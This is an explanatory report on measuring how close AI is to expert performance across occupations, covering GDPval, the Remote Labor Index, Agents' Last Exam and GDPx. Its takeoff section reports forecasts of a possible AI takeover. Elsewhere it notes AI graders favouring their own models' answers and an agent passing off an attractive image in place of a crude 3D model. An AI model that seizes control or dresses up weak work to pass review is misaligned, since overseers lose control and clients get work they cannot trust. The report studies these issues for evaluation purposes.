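# Measuring how close AI is to expert performance across occupations and fields

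## What it means to compare AI with experts in many fields

To measure how close artificial intelligence (AI) is to expert performance, researchers give AI systems the same work as skilled people and compare the results. For years they tested one subject at a time, using a board game, exam questions or programming problems. Since 2025 several groups have tested AI against skilled people in many occupations at once. These groups want to know how good AI is in each occupation, and how many months or years after matching experts in one field it matches them in another.

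### Benchmarks and their limits

The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every system faces the same tasks, so researchers can compare systems with each other, and with people who take the same test. The human baseline is the measured quality of those people's work, or the time they needed for it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a typical benchmark. When it was created in late 2023, experts with doctoral-level knowledge of the subject scored 65% and the best AI model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues of where AI has and has not overtaken expert baselines, reports that the leading models passed the experts within about a year.

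It is easy to read too much into such a score. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, contain errors, including wrong answers in the key. Models also owe some of their success to memory. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects, models could often name the faulty file from the problem description alone, and far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a more basic objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can give a system through enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason.

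Even a sound score in one field is a poor guide to performance in others. A person who passes a graduate physics exam can almost always also follow a recipe and sort out a billing mistake, so employers treat the exam as a sign of wider competence. That inference is much weaker for AI. Models had already outscored experts on GPQA when, in 2025, the leading systems scored under 5% on the newly released ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of their attempts, in a median time of 2.2 minutes. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which robots managed 12% of real household tasks. They add that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next, so these figures apply only to the dates when they were measured.

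Researchers describe AI's uneven performance across tasks as "jagged." *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved the work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system can therefore be very good on average and still fail on some tasks, and its users cannot predict which ones.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly what people can, require both breadth and depth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires versatility across many abilities and proficiency in them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade performance and generality separately. In September 2023, they rated the chatbots of the time as competent at short essays and simple coding, but on most other tasks as at best somewhat better than an unskilled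 person.

### Dividing work into occupations and tasks

To support a claim about AI and people in general, researchers need a list of what people do. They often use O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. According to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*, it has 1,016 occupational titles, with data on 923 of them. It breaks each occupation into tasks, such as drafting a contract or advising a client for a lawyer. It links its more than 19,000 task statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. O*NET also sorts occupations into broad job families, such as Legal or Management.

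The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an earlier government reference work, described the tasks of each occupation separately. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) explains that critics objected to the lack of a common language for describing different jobs. O*NET keeps the occupation-specific tasks but addresses this objection by adding layers above them, including detailed work activities, which its developers derived from the tasks. A tester can therefore draw a concrete task from a named occupation and also see which other occupations involve similar work. However, a list of tasks doesn't cover everything a job requires. An AI system might complete every task when someone assigns them one by one, yet fail to notice which of them needs doing on a given day.

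*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes profiling a system across all ten instead of giving it a single score. The team hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. Such a profile could help explain why a system fails at a job. As Burnell and colleagues say, it does not replace a test of the job itself, and most measurements across occupations test the work directly.

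### Which people AI is compared with

One well-known definition describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues remark that this leaves open which tasks and which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference because people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools. That is a good reason to distrust the phrase on its own, but testers can still measure AI against human performance if they specify which people they mean.

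AI may be compared with a junior worker still learning the job, an average worker in the occupation, a veteran professional, or the best practitioner in the world. Morris and colleagues propose a scale that makes similar distinctions using percentiles. Its lowest level for AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The upper levels are further apart in skill than in percentile. In an occupation of a million people, ten thousand are above the 99th percentile, and the best in the world may be far better than most of them.

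A percentile also depends on who is in the sample. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's written English with that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In most professional fields, the second standard is much lower. A system could do tax law better than 99% of such adults and still be worse than an ordinary tax lawyer. OpenAI chose a higher standard for GDPval, which compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of fourteen years of experience.

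Comparisons also depend on the conditions under which people work. In one study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 unusually hard published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The study therefore compares the system with unaided generalists, and leaves open how it compares with a specialist in a hospital. The time allowed also affects the result. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the best AI systems at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the AI.

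All these choices affect the date at which AI is said to match people. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 of 42 points, and the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35. The date is therefore a year earlier if the reference is silver medallists rather than gold medallists. A stricter judge might not count the 2024 result, since experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation ran for days. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Because the contestants are school students, neither result shows when AI matched research mathematicians.

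The choice of comparison group has a larger effect on when AI catches up if AI is improving slowly. Suppose that junior workers score 50 on a test and veterans score 80. If AI gains 30 points a year, it passes the veterans one year after the juniors. If it gains 10 points a year, it takes three years. This especially affects comparisons across fields. A tester who compared AI with junior lawyers and veteran accountants could find that it reached expert level in law years before accounting, only because the lawyers were less experienced.

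### Level, rate, lag and staggering

AI's progress in different fields can be plotted as lines on a graph, with date on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The height of a line at a given date is AI's level in that field, on whatever measure the graph uses. The slope is the rate, meaning how fast the level rises with the release date of new models. The lag between two fields is the time between one reaching a given level and the other reaching it. Staggering is the spread of the dates on which many fields reach expert level.

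Whether AI continues to lag in one field relative to another depends on how fast it improves in each. In the invented example below, expert level is 100 points in both fields. AI starts at 60 in field A and 40 in field B, and it gains 10 points a year in A.

| The two lines | Yearly gain in B | Gap when A reaches 100 | A reaches 100 | B reaches 100 | Lag at expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
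| Parallel | 10 points | 20 points | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Converging | 15 points | None | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |
| Diverging | 5 points | 40 points | Year 4 | Year 12 | 8 years |

Parallel lines keep the starting gap of 20 points, converging lines close it, and diverging lines widen it. All three rows begin with the same levels, so AI's current levels alone cannot show how far apart in time it will reach expert level in the two fields. A general speed-up also shortens the lag. If AI gained 20 points a year in both fields, the lag would fall from two years to one, even though the gap would stay at 20 points.

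Measurements of AI in different fields seldom share a scale. A score of 70% on a law exam and 70% on a programming test does not mean that AI is equally good at law and programming, and Margondai and colleagues warn against comparing scores between benchmarks in this way. It is easier to compare the dates when AI reaches the expert baseline in each field, provided that every field has its own baseline and the baselines represent the same kind of expert.

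### Why staggering matters to the dispute over takeoff

*AI Takeoff*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI so far beyond people that it could control the fate of civilisation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects this transition to be continuous. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has almost as large an effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. By the same account, Christiano only leaned towards this view and still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned of the dangers of AI, expects an abrupt transition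 and denies that a forerunner with most of the technology must have most of the impact. Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble human ones but who have built nothing like a human civilisation. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, adds the example of nuclear fission. A little more uranium raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out grows exponentially instead.

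AI may reach expert level in different fields years apart, so that people meet it in one occupation after another, or in all of them at about the same time. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff, used a related measure, the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast of about three years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a more compressed path, on which AI first matches the best human AI researchers and the automated research then brings it level with the best experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Continuous progress can also be fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and has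 called for a pause. Even if fields reached expert level years apart, that would not refute Yudkowsky, because a threshold may lie further along a curve that has been smooth so far. The companion page makes that point about the steady trend that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found in the length of tasks AI can do. It also says that the book's warning does not depend on the speed of takeoff.

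### Three families of measurement

Three kinds of measurement provide evidence of how well AI performs across many fields and how fast it is improving. In blind comparisons, such as GDPval, graders choose the better of two outputs, one from an AI system and one from a professional. In acceptance tests, reviewers judge whether the AI's output meets a fixed standard, namely that a client or employer could use it as delivered. In time-horizon measurements, researchers record how long each task takes a skilled person and then estimate the model's time horizon, usually the length of task it completes with 50% success.

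## Comparing AI work with professionals' work in 44 occupations

The best-known blind comparison across occupations is GDPval, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) chose occupations by economic weight and hired experienced professionals, who wrote tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and asked other professionals in the occupation which product was better. Their choices at each step affect what a score means.

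### Choosing the occupations

The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, health care and finance. Within each sector, they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with extra weight for tasks that O*NET rates as frequent, important and relevant. Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

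Every sector has roughly the same number of occupations, so small occupations are included alongside very large ones. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet both count equally in the average score. Ranking all digital occupations in a single list by total wages would have suited an estimate of AI's economic effect, since the largest occupations matter most to it. The wider spread of occupations is more useful for a study of staggering.

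The team also wanted to cover occupations that have hardly begun to use AI, so it did not start from records of what people already ask AI to do. Those records show real demand, but they contain little from such occupations.

The digital requirement has a larger effect on what GDPval can show about whether AI reaches expert level at different times in different occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the 60% threshold as a starting point, chosen to focus on occupations where AI could affect productivity most. Registered nurses meet the threshold, but their tasks in GDPval are documents such as care plans, so a high AI score on those tasks is not evidence about bedside care. GDPval leaves out construction trades, cooks and drivers. If AI reaches expert level last in physical work, the dates for these 44 occupations will be closer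 together than the dates for all work.

### Recruiting experts and writing tasks

Each task writer needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was fourteen. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and the team accepted fewer than one in ten. Most had been promoted and had managed others, so they were better than the typical worker in their field.

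Veteran professionals are better placed than typical workers to judge which tasks are realistic, and they give AI a more demanding test. There is also a good case for using typical workers, because an employer who considers giving a task to AI will compare the result with the work of whoever would otherwise do it, often someone junior. The figure of fourteen years' experience is an average over all the occupations. If experience differs between occupations, the standard that AI has to meet will differ too.

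A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product. In one example, from a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF guide for colleagues to follow when taking reservations for the club's lodgings. At least three reviewers checked each task, and one of them, from the same occupation, confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, a "gold" subset of 220, and the results below come from those. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

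GDPval uses examples that professionals chose from their own work. Exam questions with an answer key would have been much cheaper to mark, and the results would have been harder to dispute. But little professional work has an answer key, and an exam would have missed the structure, tone and layout that clients care about. A random draw from O*NET's task lists would have given a fairer picture of whole jobs, because professionals who choose their own examples may prefer work that is easy to write down. The 220 public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks against which the team measured coverage. However, a random draw would also have produced many tasks that no one could package as files, such as calming an angry customer or negotiating a lease. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversation, proprietary software or personal data.

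### Blind pairwise grading

Graders from the relevant occupation were given the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they ranked, explaining their choice. The team collected three outputs from each model on each task, and three graders compared each output with the professional's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about one working year of an expert's time.

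Pairwise grading lets a professional weigh accuracy, relevance and presentation together, as a client would. It also has no fixed ceiling, because testers can replace the human deliverables with stronger ones once models regularly beat them.

The usual alternative to direct comparison is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Rubrics make graders more consistent and show where an answer failed, and GDPval's task writers did write them. But a rubric covers only the qualities its author thought of. Acceptance tests, such as the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam, are another alternative.

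A win rate can be higher or lower than an acceptance rate, because the better of two deliverables may still be poor and the worse one may still be usable. To see how usable the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic," including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning that using the work could do serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. Nearly all the rest, a little under half of the total, were "acceptable but subpar," so an employer could have used many of the losing deliverables.

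### Results in 2025

The best model in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose roughly linearly with release date, from 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025).

It is unclear whether the OpenAI figures count ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define them as wins alone, but TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, both from OpenAI's chart. Claude's figure includes ties, so GPT-5's probably does too, and its share of outright wins would then be below 39%.

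Results varied a good deal by sector and occupation. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 was best at plain text deliverables, and Claude was best at all other formats, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

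These differences overlap, which makes the gaps between occupations hard to interpret. AI may have a low win rate in an occupation because it lacks the expertise, or because the tasks are long or require slides. Graders most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok for not fully following instructions, and work by GPT-5 for poor formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors.

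Some of those faults were easy to fix with a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. In an occupation that produces many slide decks, AI could therefore have looked well behind professionals in 2025 for a reason unrelated to professional knowledge, and could have caught up quickly.

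### How much time a model saves

OpenAI's announcement said that frontier models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. As OpenAI acknowledged, that figure leaves out the human work of checking and correcting. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated a more realistic case. A professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

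T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the time for review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time a professional needs without AI. For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109 minutes and w is 0.39. The model itself runs for about 4.5 minutes, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The task takes the professional about 404 minutes without GPT-5 and about 360 minutes with it. The professional therefore works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 and saves about 44 minutes.

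Review takes up most of the potential gain. The professional saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking. The professional can also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. If each attempt has a 39% chance of being good enough, this takes 1/0.39 attempts on average, or about 291 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.39. With a weak model, repeated attempts only add review time.

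| Model | Win rate in the formula | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The figure of 1.12 is probably too low in one respect, because it assumes that the professional discards every output that does not beat an experienced colleague's work. Most people would keep one that was good enough. If the professional also kept the losing outputs that the second group of experts rated acceptable or better, about 82% of GPT-5's work would be usable and the speed-up would be roughly 2.2. The calculation also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work.

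Other simplifications make it too high. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, although models fail more often on long tasks. In a hypothetical pair of tasks, the model wins 60% of the time on one that takes 100 minutes and 18% of the time on one that takes 708 minutes. The averages match GPT-5's, 404 minutes and 39%. But the professional would spend an average of 310 minutes redoing failed work, compared with 246 in the formula, and using the model would take longer than working without it. The formula also leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors that the reviewer misses.

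The human times are uncertain because the professionals reported their own times, which other experts in the occupation checked. Another summary in the paper of the same 220 tasks gives a mean of 9.49 hours, not 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours), which would make the speed-up 1.24. The result for GPT-5 is best read as a modest saving of uncertain size.

### Disagreement, style and small samples

Expert graders often disagreed. When two of them compared the same AI output with the professional's work, they agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one saw a tie and the other picked a winner. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

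Averaging over many graders does not remove the effect of this disagreement. If every comparison has a correct answer and each grader independently gets it wrong with probability e, two graders agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.71 when e is about 0.18. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of the time, and one whose work was always worse would win 18%. Such errors pull every win rate towards 50%. If graders disagree more about editing than about accounting, AI will appear closer to parity in editing than it really is. In practice, some disagreement reflects reasonable differences in taste, and in those cases no correct answer exists.

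The grading was also less blind than the team intended, because they removed model names from the files but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised AI work might have scored it lower out of distrust or higher out of admiration, and the results do not show which happened more often.

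Small samples are the main problem in comparing occupations. Each occupation has five public tasks, with nine comparisons per task. These 45 comparisons are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task is likely to lose most of the comparisons on it. If a model either won or lost all nine comparisons on each task, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If all 45 comparisons were independent, it would be about 7 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, so two occupations could easily differ by 20 points through luck. Grading all 30 tasks per occupation would reduce the standard error to about 9 points even in the worst case, but would require six times as much grading.

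### The test with shortened prompts

GDPval's requests contain most of the information the model needs. Graders judged 89% of the public requests well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. But someone has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

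To see how much this help mattered, the team cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The team ran this test on an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates differ from those in the main results.

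The experiment shows that GPT-5 depended on detailed instructions, but it did not test professionals with the same short prompts. The professional deliverables came from the task writers, who knew exactly what was wanted. Another professional given only the short prompt might also have done worse, or might have filled the gaps from experience of similar jobs. The drop in GPT-5's score therefore cannot show how much its lead or deficit against professionals would change in ordinary work.

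### Automated graders

Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI trained an automated grader, an AI system that predicts which of two deliverables a professional would prefer. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5, and it agreed with humans less often when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

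The automated grader also worked better in some fields than others. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because the grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language and had trouble with sound. Three of the 12 were for software developers, which left the grader with two public tasks for that occupation. OpenAI offered the tool as an experimental service and still recommended expert grading.

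Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has replaced the experts entirely with AI judges. Its version, GDPval-AA, uses the 220 public tasks. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model works in an isolated computer environment with web access and has up to 250 turns to produce its files. One of three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compares two anonymous submissions. Rotating the judges reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own style, but not the effect of any preference that all three share and professionals lack, such as one for longer or more polished documents.

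The comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, and a model with a 29-point lead should win about 54% of the time. Testers can use the ratings to rank dozens of models without comparing every pair, but a single rating has no meaning until someone fixes a reference point.

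### Scores in 2026

Models passed the professionals on GDPval soon after its release. The 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reports several models above 50%, with the best at about 74%, counting ties. Argus Report, a news site, gives 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, but does not say whether that includes ties. If expert graders make errors at about the rate estimated above, a score in the low eighties may be near the maximum for any model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, takes its GDPval scores from OpenAI's public leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check on OpenAI's numbers. The chart shows wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option.

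At 74%, GDPval's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.85 if the professional accepted ties and the other times stayed the same. That is much larger than GPT-5's 1.12 but far below the hundredfold figure.

GDPval-AA shows a much bigger lead over people. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 in a new version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1531. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 818 points means winning more than 99% of comparisons with professionals. Newer models may explain some of the difference from the 74% in the poster, but the rating of 1000 is weak evidence about how far models are ahead of professionals. The judges were AI systems, and a win probability that close to 100% is very sensitive to how the rating model fits the data. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark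 Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI at work, objected to the AI judges and to the unclear origin of the human rating.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the reference point to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it sets at 1600. On the late November leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points each way, so the three are effectively level. The ratings show which models are best at these tasks, but they no longer show how far models are from human performance. In October 2026 the company also dropped GDPval-AA from the index it uses to summarise models' capabilities.

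These later scores can't show whether AI still trails professionals in the occupations where it trailed in 2025, because each score is an average over all 44. Every occupation contributes five tasks and so carries equal weight, which limits how many could still be below 50%. With an overall score of 74%, the maximum is 22, and that would require perfect or nearly perfect scores in all the others. If the 83% for GPT-5.4 counts ties, the maximum is 14. The real numbers are probably much smaller, and the same averages are also consistent with AI having passed the professionals in all 44. To measure the lags, OpenAI would need to publish expert-graded results for each occupation from several generations of models, preferably on all 1,320 tasks.

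## Testing whether finished projects would be accepted

Acceptance tests count how often AI's work meets a fixed standard, and AI has scored much lower on them than on GDPval. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared GDPval with two such tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The best scores then were 74% on GDPval (counting ties), 30% on APEX-Agents (a test in law, banking and consulting) and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (a collection of freelance projects). Scores on the two acceptance tests have since risen a lot but are still far apart from each other.

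These tests evaluate agents, which are AI models that work through a job in many steps using tools such as a web browser or design software. Developers call the program that connects a model to its tools a harness.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

A team from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of its tasks come from real jobs. The team hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. The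 projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200.

The team started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended up with projects in 23 of them. It left out jobs that involve physical work, conversation with the client or teamwork, as well as jobs whose results evaluators could not easily view in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham point out that the viewing requirement skews the set towards multimedia projects. The projects are real remote work, but they are not representative of office work as a whole.

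Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the client's brief and the freelancer's own product. The AI's work passes if most of them think it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Freelancers can often revise a draft after the client comments on it, but the agent gets only one attempt, so some of its failed work might have passed after a round of comments.

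The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders. Agreement was easy because almost every project failed in the first round. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people can judge borderline work reliably, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

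At launch the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap jobs, worth $1,720 in total, about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Across the agents, about 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files; some had more than one of these problems. Some videos were far too short, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

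Newer models do much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered these results in July, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. On the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% (50 projects).

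Better models probably account for most of the rise, but part of it comes from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the team had extended the time limit and added software. The three models in the July update ranged from 6.3% to 15.8% with similar setups, although Fable 5, which costs more to run, had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

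The team also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched theirs. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators had passed 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI systems are weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how close they are to professionals.

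### Code-graded work in Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to give wider coverage without the cost of human graders. Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led its development, and it was released in June 2026. More than 300 practitioners turned projects they had completed into tasks, in 55 subfields that the team grouped into 13 industry clusters. The subfields come from O*NET and the US government's standard list of occupations, and leave out physical work. By the team's count, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 and the Remote Labor Index 14. The full collection has 1,490 tasks, 152 of which were public at launch. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the tasks take people anywhere from hours to weeks.

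Computer programs do most of the grading. If the agent has to plan the path of a cutting machine, for example, a program might first check whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise the program measures how closely the finished surface would match the intended shape. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit, but the team also reports the average score with partial credit. For a few kinds of output, such as video, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

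Grading with code is consistent, and testers can repeat it cheaply for every new model, but it restricts what they can measure. A program can check the total in a legal bill much more easily than whether a letter will reassure a worried client, so testers who insist on checkable results will tend to choose tasks like the bill. If AI is better at checkable tasks than at others, these scores will make it look closer to expert level in the whole occupation than it is.

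Launch reports differ on the scores. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an early account, gives 26.2% for the best agent overall and an average of 2.6% on the hardest of three tiers. The paper by Sun and colleagues gives 24.0% for the best agent overall, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and an average below 1% on the hardest tier. In that paper, 2.6% is the highest score that any combination of model and harness achieved on the hardest tier, or one task out of 38.

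By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6%, according to Berkeley RDI. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, with 38.2% on 147 public tasks. The leaderboard is published by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses a revised set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 45.9%, and Opus 5.5 has 43.4%. Opus 5.5 ran in the same harness both times, so its extra five points probably come mainly from the change of tasks. That makes 38.2% the best figure to compare with the 24.0% at launch.

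### Fields chosen for their value in GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, launched GDPx in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from sectors where the best models are worth their high cost. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from a list of occupations. GDPx covers chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading and law. It also covers alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

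This selection is reasonable for a company deciding which model to buy. It is less suitable for measuring how far apart the dates are when AI reaches expert level in different fields, because it leaves out fields where developers have less money to gain, and AI may reach expert level in those later. Like GDPval's omission of physical work, this could make the spread of dates look too small.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* got its 206 tasks from 14 specialist data companies. Three worked on chip design and two on materials science, but each of the other nine fields had a single supplier. A low score in law may therefore mean that models are bad at law, or that the law supplier made its tasks unusually difficult.

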